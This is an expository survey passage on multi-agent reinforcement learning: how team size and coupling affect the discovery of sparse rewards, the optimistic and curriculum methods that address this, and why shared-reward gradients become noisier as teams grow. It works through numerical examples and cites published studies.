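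Testing bonuses one at a time can also lead a designer to discard two that would work together. For ten robots at p = 0.5, A is worth 0.02 and B is worth 0.1. A bonus of 0.05 per robot for choosing A raises A only to 0.07, so the team still ends up at all B. A second bonus of 0.05 also fails when tested alone. Together, the two bonuses raise A to 0.12, and the team climbs to the optimum.

A successful test with one team size also doesn't show that a reward will work with another. For example, the reward for tidying shelves could be a shaping term, added to keep idle robots busy. It would do no harm in a trial with seven robots starting from p = 0.5, but with eight robots the team would lose nine of its ten points.

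Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024), in *GOV-REK*, argue that reward engineering seldom transfers to other multi-agent problems and is wasted when a system's dynamics change drastically. They instead search over rewards automatically. Their program draws candidate bonuses from a family of simple geometric shapes laid over the state space or the joint action space, trains agents briefly on each, and discards the worst. It then gives the survivors three times as much training and repeats the process, altering some of the best candidates. In their experiments, this gave agents a head start in learning. The designer must still supply a suitable family of shapes, and the method uses many training runs in place of inspection. Rana and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes because they consider a joint search over policies and reward models infeasible for complex tasks.

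### What a plot leaves out

Researchers have plotted reward landscapes, mostly for single agents. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted expected return for 27 widely used environments and found frequent cliffs along the policy gradient direction, where a small step in the parameters causes a large drop in return. The plots helped explain a practical difference between A2C, which often stepped off the cliffs, and PPO, which avoided them. A partial view of a landscape can therefore be useful if it follows a direction that matters for learning.

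A surface plot can show how the return varies in only two directions, and the choice of directions can hide the optimum. Suppose ten robots play the lifting game, and the plot shows the return against two robots' probabilities of choosing A, with the other eight held at 0.5. The surface rises smoothly from 0.44, where both robots choose A, to 0.60, where both choose B, with no sign that a return of 10 is possible. All 45 pairs of robots give the same plot. A single curve showing the return when all ten robots share the same probability p would reveal the 10 and the dip before it. But to draw that curve, the designer must already suspect that the robots should change their probabilities together.

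Other plotting choices lose information too. *SLOPE* (2026), a single-agent study, compares three methods by plotting the rewards their learned models predict. It compresses each state into two dimensions and excludes successful states because their very high values would distort the plot. The resulting surfaces show which model offers guidance on the way to the goal but omit the goal itself.

For teams, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) plots two properties of the reward instead of the return. Alignment is how reliably an action that raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's, and sensitivity is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with everyone else's. Estimating these from samples and projecting them onto a plane requires no training, so comparing candidate rewards takes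 little computation. In simulations of exploring rovers with noisy movements, the method identified good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulation did in the harder, changing environment. Agogino and Tumer also used it to design new rewards suited to what the rovers could observe.

The plots take less computation because they leave out the learning process, but this also means they don't show where learning ends. In the lifting game, every robot receives the team reward, so alignment is perfect by definition, yet a team of eight still ends up with every robot choosing B. The sensitivity plot would give some warning, since each robot has little influence on the 10 points. But it averages over sampled situations, which would rarely include the one that matters, where every other robot chooses A.

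Recent theory measures more directly where learning ends. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) defines a ball around each stable equilibrium, inside which convergence is certain, and studies the probability that learning enters the ball of a good one. That probability is more useful to a designer than a surface plot, but it depends on the learner as well as the reward. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict, and calculates the share of starting points that lead to a cooperative equilibrium. The share always lies between 1/16 and 3/4. Even with the same payoffs, a lower learning rate can increase it when the players are patient and seldom explore.

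Debugging is also hard because sensible behaviour can look like a fault. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of −2, the best policy is for both to follow their signals, which earns 5.36 on average. With a penalty of −20, following the signals earns −0.4 on average, and the rescuers do better by always entering the same fixed door, which earns 0. The best policy changes at a penalty of −18.75. An engineer who saw the rescuers ignoring their signals might look for a bug in the perception code, when the cause is the size of the penalty for splitting up.

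### Learning from good outcomes

Researchers can keep the reward as it is and change how agents learn from it. In the climbing game, a looks bad because agents average its payoffs. If each agent instead judged an action by its best payoff so far, it would rate a at 11, b at 7 and c at 5 or 6, and both agents would choose a. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a method of this kind, distributed Q-learning, in 2000. Its agents raise their estimates after good results and ignore bad ones, which they assume were caused by a teammate's mistake.

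One weakness of pure optimism is that agents can fail to coordinate when there are several equally good optima. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and agents are penalized if they mix up the two good ones. With a penalty of −10, optimists who pick at random between the two good actions average 0, less than the safe option gives. Claus and Boutilier's purely optimistic learners did badly in this game. A version that weighted its optimism by how likely the partner was to cooperate reached an optimum every time, but it requires agents to observe each other's actions.

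Optimistic learners also do badly when rewards are noisy. In a variant of the climbing game, the joint action (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always giving 7. An agent that remembers only the best result rates b at 14, above the 11 for a, and chooses wrongly. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, reduces this optimism by using a high learning rate when results are better than expected and a low one when they are worse. Wei and Luke's lenient learners ignore most bad results at first, because their teammates are then acting almost at random, and gradually move to ordinary averaging, which corrects for lucky draws. Across a range of repeated and multi-state games, their algorithm was in the top rank more often than any alternative they tested.

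The idea also works with modern policy-gradient methods. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds optimism to MAPPO, and the modified version finds the optimum of the climbing game while the baseline stays at an inferior solution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a mathematical footing by treating it as a taste for risk. They replace the average of an action's payoffs R with

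(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

which approaches the plain average as β goes to 0 and the best case as β grows. For the first agent in the climbing game, facing a random partner, a modest β is enough to reverse the ranking.

| Action | Average (β near 0) | β = 0.2 | Best case (β very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.03 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.50 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 2.26 | 5 |

Noise in the rewards is still a weakness. If the reward for (b, b) is randomly either 14 or 0, the value of b at β = 0.2 rises to 6.95, above the value of a.

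Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with two agents each. In a small grid world with a risky optimum and a safe, inferior equilibrium, ordinary learners spent most of their time at the safe point and optimistic ones at the optimum. The gain was slight on the second task, balancing a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning, with a standard deviation of 4.1 for the latter. Optimism seems to help most where the reward draws learners toward an inferior equilibrium, which may not happen much in the ball task.

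In a large team, optimism also depends on luck. An optimistic robot in the lifting game will favour A once it has received the 10 points, but the whole team must first choose A together. If every robot chooses at random, the chance of this on each trial is 1 in 128 for seven robots, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about 1 in 10^30 for a hundred.

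## How long does a team take to find a sparse reward, and what shortens the search?

The time a team takes to find a sparse reward depends mainly on how many agents must act together to earn it. Researchers call this number the coupling. In the lifting game, the coupling equals the size of the team, so each extra robot makes the 10 points harder to find. In other tasks, the coupling stays the same as the team grows, and extra agents can make the reward easier to find.

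### All, some or any

Suppose each exploring robot has a chance p of doing the right thing on a given try, independently of the others. If k particular robots must all do it together, the chance of success is p^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 6 that is one in a million, so the team needs a million tries on average. If any one of n robots is enough, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is 47% for six robots, or about two tries. There are also tasks where any k of the n robots will do. The chance is then

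Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j),

summed over j from k to n. With p = 0.1, a team of twenty that needs any three succeeds 32% of the time.

| Robots (n) | All needed | Any half needed | Any three needed | Any one needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in a million | 1 in 63 | 1.6% | 47% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 612 | 7.0% | 65% |
| 20 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 140,000 | 32% | 88% |
| 50 | 1 in 10^50 | 1 in 10^12 | 89% | 99.5% |

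Each row has the same joint action space throughout, but for fifty robots the chance of success ranges from 1 in 10^50 to 99.5%. Su and colleagues' claim that sparse rewards become exponentially harder to discover is right when the coupling rises with team size, even if only half the team has to take part. The claim is wrong when the coupling is fixed, because the chance of success then stays the same if the task needs particular robots and rises if any robots will do. The needle game belongs in the first column, with p = 1/5 and all ten robots needed, which gives a chance of 1 in 9,765,625.

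These odds also apply only if the robots explore independently. If each of the six robots has ten actions and a shared random signal sometimes makes them all try the same one, they all choose "lift" in one out of ten of those tries, instead of one in a million. This only works when every robot needs the same action, but some of the search methods below use a similar idea and give the whole team one target to explore.

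A long task is much harder to complete by chance when mistakes undo progress, because its length then adds to the exponent in the same way as coupling does. Say two robots have a 1 in 100 chance of pushing a crate together at each step, and the crate has to move five cells. If the crate slides back to the start whenever they miss a step, they need five joint pushes in a row, which takes about ten billion steps on average. If the crate stays where they leave it, they need only five joint pushes in total, which takes 500 steps on average.

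### When a larger team sees more reward

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that in some environments a larger team makes useful rewards more frequent. Their example has a switch and a dispenser. Visiting the switch earns no reward but arms the dispenser, and the next visit to the dispenser earns a reward of r and disarms it. Teammates split their pooled rewards equally.

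A lone agent always gets 0 at the switch, so it has to work out that the later reward depended on the earlier visit. With teammates, it gets at least r/n at the switch whenever one of them is collecting. If each teammate is at the dispenser with chance q, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − (1 − q)^(n−1), the "any one" formula again. The theorem applies only when rewards arrive during the episode and any agent can collect them, so it doesn't cover a lift that needs every agent.

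With two useless places added, a single agent using Q-learning reached 25.2% of the best possible reward for one agent. Two agents reached 66.5% of the best possible reward for two, and adding more agents brought diminishing returns.

The drawback is in credit assignment, working out how much each agent's action contributed to the result. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the information the shared reward carries about what team members did falls to zero as the team grows without limit. Radke and colleagues saw signs of this in Cleanup, a game in which agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. Teams of two and four earned the most and split the work sensibly. In a team of six, two of the three cleaners mostly cleaned the same stretch of river.

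### The multi-rover task

In the multi-rover task, rovers drive around a flat world looking for points of interest. Researchers can directly set the coupling, which is the minimum number of rovers that must be within range of a point at the same time to observe it. With fewer, the team earns nothing for that point. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the team reward is the percentage of points observed by the end of the episode. The rovers have to infer the coupling from their rewards. Each rover can also compute its distance to the nearest point, which gives it a dense reward of its own.

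Khadka and colleagues reported results at couplings of one, three and seven. MADDPG, a well-known method with centralised critics, and a more stable variant of it both got worse quickly beyond three. Raising the coupling doesn't enlarge the state space or make it harder for the rovers to see and steer, so they attribute the decline to the team objective alone. This is about as close as the experiments come to a controlled test of the arithmetic above, because the rule for rewarding the team changes while the rovers' abilities stay the same.

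Rovers trained on the team reward plus the distance reward learned to drive to points of interest, but some went alone and others wandered. A search over weightings of the two rewards found none that worked.

The method that did work, MERL, keeps the two rewards apart. It runs as follows.

1. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of ten teams, scores each by its team reward alone, and makes altered copies of the best.
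2. Meanwhile, a gradient-based learner trains one more team on the distance reward alone, using experience from all the teams.
3. From time to time, the algorithm copies this team into the population in place of the weakest member. If its skills help the team reward, its descendants survive.

The distance reward raises p in the calculation above. If seven rovers must meet at a point and each gets there one time in ten, they succeed once in ten million tries. If training raises each rover's chance to one in two, they succeed once in 128. Evolution then only has to find which rovers should go where. MERL learned the task at a coupling of seven, meaning that seven rovers had to meet at a point, where earlier methods without shaped rewards had failed entirely. The distance reward depends on a designer who knows that getting close to a point is useful. Difference rewards, which measure each agent's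 effect on the team's result, can also help rovers in coupled tasks.

Scores on the multi-rover task are hard to compare across papers because the rewards differ. For instance, *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) tests couplings of one to four but gives a small local reward to any rover that comes within range of an unobserved point.

### Why novelty bonuses scale badly

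When the task gives no reward, a common way to search is to give agents a bonus for visiting new states. A typical bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to state s and β scales the bonus. This works well for a single agent in a small environment. Each visit to a state shrinks its bonus, so the agent keeps moving until it has explored the environment.

A bonus for visiting new states becomes less useful as a team grows, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain et al., 2021) includes a Push-Box task in which two agents must push a heavy box to the wall of a 15 by 15 grid. The box moves only if both agents push in the same direction at once. The box and the agents can each be in any of 225 cells, which gives 225³, or about 11 million, joint states. With ten agents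 there would be about 7 × 10^25. Almost every joint state is then new, so the bonus is about the same everywhere and no longer helps the team decide where to explore.

Rewarding each agent for visiting cells that are new to it avoids this count, but the agents can each visit all 225 cells without moving the box. They may also duplicate each other's searches.

Liu and colleagues tried a count-based bonus, with counts shared across the agents, on Push-Box and two other sparse-reward tasks in which agents must hold doors open for each other. The bonus failed on all three, as did ordinary random exploration and two methods that reward agents for influencing one another.

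### Searching a few variables first

Cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE) is based on the observation that a reward often depends on only a few state variables. In Push-Box, only the box's position matters, and it has 225 possible values regardless of the number of agents. Because the relevant variables aren't known in advance, CMAE starts with single variables and works up to combinations.

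1. It counts how often the team has seen each value of each variable, such as the box's horizontal position.
2. Every few episodes, it picks a variable or combination whose visits are unevenly spread, since the team has probably neglected some of its values.
3. From a sample of past states, it takes the one with the rarest value and makes it a goal for the whole team.
4. It trains a separate set of exploration policies to reach that goal, while the main policies learn from the real reward using all the data.
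5. Now and then, it adds combinations with one more variable.

The paper supports this with a game in which two players have l actions each. If the payoff depends on only one player's action, searching each player's actions separately finds the best payoff in on the order of l trials, while searching all the pairs takes on the order of l². With 100 actions each, the separate searches take hundreds of trials at most, and searching the pairs takes up to ten thousand. If the payoff depends on both players, the separate searches fail and the pairs must still be searched, so the total is l + l², which is still on the order of l². The method therefore saves many trials when few variables matter, and the trials it adds otherwise are few by comparison. Having few variables that matter is also what made rewards with only low-order interactions easy to learn.

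A shared goal also shortens the search on its own, though by less. Two players with five actions each will cover all 25 pairs of actions in 25 trials if they always agree to try the least-tried pair. If they choose at random, they need about 95 trials on average.

CMAE solved Push-Box and the two door tasks every time within 3 million steps, fewer than the number of joint states in Push-Box. The gains were smaller in StarCraft battles that reward only a win. With three marines on each side, CMAE won 47.7% of battles on average, compared with 11.7% for the best alternative, though its results varied widely between runs. When it explored the full state space instead of a few variables at a time, it won 9.4%. On a harder map, where three units face five, neither CMAE nor any alternative won a battle.

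No team in these tests had more than three agents. The method also needs a state given as a list of meaningful variables, and in practice it never combined more than three of them. A designer who used raw camera images instead would lose most of the benefit.

### Scoring each agent's part in the search

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, keep the bonus but try to reward each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration. At each step, they compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had stood still.

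1. A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation into four numbers. Joined together, these describe the whole team, so a team of ten has forty.
2. For each agent, the method makes a second description in which that agent's current observation gives way to its previous one.
3. It measures how far each description lies from its nearest neighbours among the team's past descriptions, and takes the larger distance as a common radius.
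4. Within that radius, it counts how many of the agent's own past observations resemble its real observation (m) and how many resemble the substitute (m′).
5. The raw score is ψ(m + 1) − ψ(m′ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.

The published algorithm seems to do the opposite of its stated aim, which is to reward an agent when its real observation fits the team's behaviour better than the substitute does. It reverses the sign of the score before turning it into a positive bonus. The bonus is 1.38 when the real observation has 3 neighbours and the substitute has 10, and 0.29 when the counts are swapped. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for moving somewhere unfamiliar, as it would with an ordinary novelty bonus, and its teammates affect the bonus only through the radius. The experiments may still show that the bonus works, but they are weak evidence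 for the stated explanation of why it works.

In those experiments, Aydeniz and colleagues trained rovers with MAPPO and compared the new bonus with one based only on the novelty of each rover's own observations. With two points of interest and couplings of three, four and five (for teams of six, eight and ten, respectively), the older bonus did moderately well and the new one did better at every coupling. When there was a single distant point and just enough rovers to observe it, from three to six, rovers with the older bonus never observed it, while those with the new one learned to.

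The binomial formula helps to explain why the smaller teams had the harder search, even though their joint action spaces were smaller. If each rover is near the point one time in ten, all five rovers in a team of five are there together once in 100,000 tries, but at least five in a team of ten are there once in 612. The second point of interest also helped the larger teams, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

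Agents learned faster with a mixture of the two bonuses in some settings. The best weight for the older bonus was 0.5 where it worked moderately well alone, and 0.1 where it failed.

In the rover task, the method also multiplies the bonus by a point's value when a rover comes within range of it, which gives the rovers some indication of which points are valuable before they earn any team reward. The comparison didn't include CMAE or MERL. The largest team had ten rovers, and Aydeniz and colleagues expect the neighbour counts to become less accurate as teams grow.

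### Starting with an easier task

Curricula change the task so that the reward is common at first. The simplest kind starts the agents close to the goal and gradually moves them away. With the crate that slides back after every missed step, robots that start one push from the end find the reward in about 100 tries. Once they have learned that push, the designer can start them two pushes away, where they again need about 100 tries to find the new one. Five stages take about 500 tries, compared with ten billion steps without the curriculum.

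A demonstration can supply starting points for training if the simulator can restart from any moment in the recording. Agents can also copy the recorded actions directly, which removes the need to discover the reward. In theory, recordings of players in a Nash equilibrium can spare a learner an exponential search. But for a tightly coupled task, making the recording requires a whole team that can already do it.

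Another kind of curriculum starts with a small team. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a few agents, double the team by cloning each one, train again, and repeat until the team is large enough. The agents use attention networks, which can process information about any number of teammates. Agents that do well in a small team may adapt badly to a large one, so the method keeps several groups at each stage, trains various combinations of them further, and selects the best.

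Long and colleagues used a curriculum to train up to 24 agents in a cooperative food-collecting game, and 24 sheep with 16 wolves in a survival game. At that size, their sheep earned ten times as much as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. However, all the games included extra shaped rewards to make training easier, so we can learn little from the results about finding a sparse reward.

In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined both kinds of curriculum in a method called VACL, which they tested on truly sparse rewards.

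1. The designer supplies easy tasks, such as agents that start next to the landmarks they have to reach.
2. VACL sorts tasks by the current success rate into solved, active and unsolved, and trains mostly on the active ones.
3. When an active task becomes solved, VACL creates new tasks by changing its starting positions and goals slightly, in a direction that leads away from other solved tasks. It discards impossible ones, such as those with a landmark inside a wall.
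4. Once training has converged for one team size, VACL gradually mixes in tasks with a larger team, usually twice the size, until those have replaced the old ones.

In the main test, n agents earn a positive reward only when they occupy all n landmarks, so the number of agents that must coordinate grows with the team. With eight agents, all five alternative methods failed. VACL also trained 100 agents on one desktop computer and reached 98% coverage of the landmarks. An earlier method had reached 89% with dense rewards and communication between agents.

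Doubling the team size between training stages works because agents that succeed at one size are likely to succeed at the next. If 50 agents occupy all their landmarks 90% of the time, and each succeeds or fails independently, then 100 agents with the same skill would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which gives them plenty of reward to learn from. If each of the 100 agents instead found a landmark only one time in ten, the team would succeed once in 10^100 tries. The coupling is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from p, each agent's chance of success. Large couplings are still difficult for skilled agents, since 100 agents that are each 99% reliable all succeed only 37% of the time.

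In another task, two agents had to lock two boxes and return to where they started. VACL succeeded 97.3% of the time. An older curriculum that starts agents near the goal and varies the starting points at random succeeded only 5.0% of the time, although it had reached 76.7% on a single-agent task. Moving the start away from the goal therefore isn't always enough for a team, and the choice of new tasks matters too.

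VACL requires a designer who can set the starting positions and goals, knows which tasks are easy, and can check which are possible. The agents must also be interchangeable, because they share one policy. Training can't start with a small team if the task itself needs a large one. If a crate takes six robots to lift, two robots can't practice on it, so the designer would have to begin with a lighter crate. More recent work, such as *CCL* (2025), builds curricula for teams with sparse rewards by letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents.

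### Learning from every outcome

Agents can also learn from episodes in which they earned no reward. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) replace the reward with a goal, such as reducing the enemies' total health to zero. A battle that the team loses with 40 points of enemy health remaining fails to reach that goal, but it is still an example of how to reduce enemy health to 40. Their method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), learns from such examples.

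1. The agents play an episode, aiming for the goal, and store what happened.
2. The method takes one agent's observation and action at some moment, and pairs them with the outcome the team had reached some random number of steps later.
3. It trains two networks, one for observations with actions and one for outcomes, to place true pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart. The distance then indicates how likely an action is to lead to an outcome.
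4. It trains the agents' shared policy, which takes a target outcome as an input, to choose actions that lie close to that target. The targets in training are outcomes the team has already reached, and the real goal serves as the target only while the agents play.

Nimonkar and colleagues tested ICRL on five maps in SMAX, the StarCraft-like game in which centralised learning had difficulty. The comparison methods received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing else. At its best point in training, ICRL won between 84% and 100% of battles on every map. IPPO won none, and MAPPO won 36% on the easiest map and none on the other four. One of the maps was a version of the three-against-five battle on which CMAE had failed, and ICRL won 95% of battles there.

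Adding noise to MAPPO's actions or parameters still produced no wins on the map tested, so extra random exploration doesn't account for the difference. Relabelling failures isn't enough either, since a simpler method that also does this had no wins on the same map after 8 million steps, when ICRL was winning 82% of the time. Early in training, ICRL's agents fled to the edge of the map. Later they stood still and shot, and then they learned to retreat while firing and to concentrate on one enemy at a time.

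ICRL's goal singles out enemy health, which falls gradually during a battle, while the other methods received only wins and losses, which could make the comparison unfair. To check this, the researchers gave ICRL one full example of a winning state, without indicating which part of it mattered, and it did even better. Its advantage was less clear on maps with random positions and unit types, where MAPPO ended with the better policy for five agents and ICRL won more with ten, the largest team tested. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) brought the contrastive approach to PPO.

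ICRL also learned to control single robots by treating each limb as a separate agent. A four-legged robot controlled this way spent 271 of 1,000 steps at its target, against 235 when one policy controlled all the legs. A humanoid spent 3.4 steps at its target with separate agents and 0.2 with a single policy, while a two-legged runner spent about 902 with either. Splitting a body into agents doesn't change its possible movements, so the number of joint actions can't explain the differences. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that each agent has fewer policies to search when it controls only one limb.

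A team can learn from its failures only if they differ in some informative way. In the needle game every wrong joint action has the same outcome, so relabelling the failures gives no clue to the right action. The lifting game is more promising if the robots can observe how many of them have joined the lift. From attempts in which three or four joined, they could learn that choosing A raises the number, and work towards ten before ever earning the 10 points. But the designer would first have to set "ten robots at the lift" as the goal, which requires the same knowledge as adding a bonus for choosing A.

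## Why does a shared reward tell each agent less as the team grows?

Once a team has found a reward, each agent still has to work out whether its own action helped. In a large team, most of the variation in the team reward comes from other agents' actions, and to any one agent that variation looks like random noise. The noise typically grows in proportion to the number of agents, so it is a much milder problem than the exponential search for a tightly coupled reward, although researchers sometimes conflate the two.

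### How teammates' actions get into an agent's gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate how a small change to an agent's policy would change the expected return. In a one-step game, the simplest estimate for agent i is

ĝᵢ = (R − b) ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ).

Here R is the team reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the action just taken more likely. The update makes the agent's action more likely when R is above b and less likely when R is below b. Averaged over many episodes, the estimate equals the true gradient, but a single estimate can be far off because R depends on all n actions and the agent attributes all of it to its own.

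Suppose each of n robots picks a right or a wrong action with equal probability, adding 1 to the team reward if right and −1 if wrong. Write xⱼ for robot j's contribution. The average reward is 0, so the baseline is 0 too. If each policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of the right action, then ∇ log πᵢ is xᵢ/2, and

ĝᵢ = xᵢR/2 = 1/2 + (xᵢ/2) × (the sum of the other robots' contributions).

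The 1/2 is the true gradient, which doesn't depend on team size. The rest is noise from the other robots, with mean 0 and variance (n − 1)/4. A robot's estimate has the right sign 62% of the time in a team of 11, but only 54% of the time in a team of 101, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Averaging over a batch of episodes reduces the noise, but the team needs n − 1 episodes per update to bring the noise's standard deviation down to the size of the signal. That is 9 episodes for ten robots and 99 for a hundred. Dividing the team reward by n doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally. Testing one robot at a time while the others repeat their actions takes a similar number of trials, n + 1 if each robot has two actions. When all the robots explore at once, each can learn from every episode but has to average out the effects of the others' actions.

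Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version for tasks with many steps. They compared two estimates of the same agent's gradient, one using the value of the whole joint action and the other using the value of the agent's own action averaged over what its teammates might do. The first estimate has extra variance of at most

(n − 1)ε²G² / (1 − γ²),

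where ε is the most that any agent's action can raise or lower the expected return compared with its usual behaviour, and G is the largest possible size of ∇ log πᵢ. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, turn this into a convenient approximation:

Var(ĝᵢ) ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (n − 1) σ²(others).

The approximation is rough, since Kuba and colleagues proved only an upper limit. The noise comes from exploration, so it shrinks as teammates settle on their actions. In the example, a teammate that chooses correctly 90% of the time adds 36% as much variance as one that chooses at random. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower limit for tasks whose value is a sum of parts that each depend on only some agents. Under certain conditions, leaving out the parts that an agent doesn't affect is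 guaranteed to reduce the variance of its gradient.

COMA uses a counterfactual baseline, which compares an agent's action with its alternatives while its teammates' actions stay fixed. This baseline removes the factor n − 1 from the bound. Yang and Liu list COMA's variance as growing with the team, which contradicts this theorem. The agent's own exploration still adds noise, and Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises it. In their small example with three actions, one of them rare and very valuable, the variance was 673 with this baseline and 1,015 with COMA's.

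Cross-agent noise also appears in teams of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate of what the team would lose without a given agent. The shared reward was about 2.4 times as noisy as the estimate with three agents, 6.7 times with six and 11 times with nine, a roughly linear increase. With nine agents, training was faster in 24 of 30 comparisons when it used a less noisy signal with the same expected update as the shared reward. With three agents, reducing the noise made no measurable difference to training.

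### When the reward is almost always zero

A proposition in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) shows a much steeper decline. In the game it considers, n agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and estimate their own gradients from a single sample. The chance that the team's step points in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^n.

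The result depends on the exact reward. In the proposition, the reward is 1 when all the actions are equal, but in the proof it is 1 only when every agent chooses 1. Under the first reward, all zeros is as good as all ones, so the true gradient at the starting point is exactly zero and no direction is right. Under the second reward, the result is correct. All the agents choose 1 with probability 0.5^n, and when they do, every agent's estimate points towards 1. The rest of the time, the reward and the estimates are zero, so the agents don't move, whereas the robots in the additive example often step in the wrong direction.

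Lowe and colleagues note that the variance of the gradient estimate in this game falls as the team grows. In their units, the variance with n agents is 0.5^n − 0.5^(2n), and the true gradient is 0.5^n. The true gradient shrinks faster than the estimate's standard deviation, so the team must average over 2^n − 1 episodes per update to make the two equal.

| Agents (n) | Episodes per update, additive reward | Episodes per update, reward only if all choose 1 |
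|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 99 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Both columns describe teams with 2^n joint actions. With the additive reward, every episode contains some information about every agent, mixed with noise from the others. Lowe and colleagues use the needle-in-a-haystack reward with two actions per agent, which is zero in nearly every episode. Better credit assignment helps with the additive reward but not with the sparse one, because there an agent can seldom change the result by itself. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) repeats the 0.5^n result as a difficulty of joint action spaces without mentioning the reward, which makes a result about one sparse reward look general.

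Lowe and colleagues proposed MADDPG as a remedy, whose centralised critics see every agent's actions. They tested it on cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, and its advantage didn't grow with the team. MADDPG's agents had 44% fewer collisions in a team of three, and 14% fewer in a team of six, than agents whose critics saw only their own actions. By six agents, the two methods left the agents almost equally far from the landmarks.

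### Guidance from an engineering model

Engineers already know roughly how some systems should operate. Queueing theory, for example, suggests how to spread work over servers, though it doesn't specify where each job should go. Yang and Liu's method, Descent-Guided Policy Gradient (DG-PG), uses such models to give each agent a second, less noisy learning signal.

1. The designer describes the system by a list of quantities x, such as the load on each server.
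2. An analytical model supplies a reference state x̃, the values those quantities should have. For servers, each one's share of the total load matches its share of the total capacity.
3. The method measures the deviation from the reference as d = ½‖x − x̃‖².
4. For each agent, it calculates how the agent's action changed d. This is the inner product ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩, where zᵢ is the effect of the action on x.
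5. It mixes the result with the agent's usual advantage Aᵢ, an estimate of how much better the return was than expected: (1 − α)Aᵢ − α⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose two servers have capacities of 10 and 30 and a total load of 20, so the reference loads are 5 and 15. After the latest jobs arrive, the actual loads are 8 and 12. An agent that put a job of size 2 on the first server gets a guidance term of 2 × (8 − 5) = 6, which makes it less likely to choose that server in future. If it had used the second server and the loads had ended up the same, the term would have been 2 × (12 − 15) = −6, which would make that choice more likely. Other agents affect the term only through the load on the server the agent chose.

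The theory makes three main assumptions: each quantity in x changes by a limited amount per step, however many agents there are; the reference doesn't depend on the agents' policies; and moving towards the reference from any other state raises the expected return.

Yang and Liu measured the noise in a one-step game where n agents each place one unit of demand on one of n resources and share a penalty for congestion. They kept the policies fixed and sampled 4,000 joint actions for each of five random versions of the game. The variance of the ordinary gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than linearly in the number of agents. The variance of the guidance term levelled off near 2 from 100 agents onwards.

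The combined signal is noisier than the guidance term. Yang and Liu prove that its variance stays bounded at the best choice of α, but that choice approaches 1 as the team grows, so the agents stop learning from the team reward. Their large experiments fix α at 0.9, which multiplies the variance from the team reward by 0.01. This leaves a variance of about 57 at 1,500 agents in the congestion game, and it still grows with the team. Their theorem that the number of updates doesn't depend on team size has the same problem, because it assumes that the variance stays bounded while α is fixed.

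### Results with up to 1,500 agents

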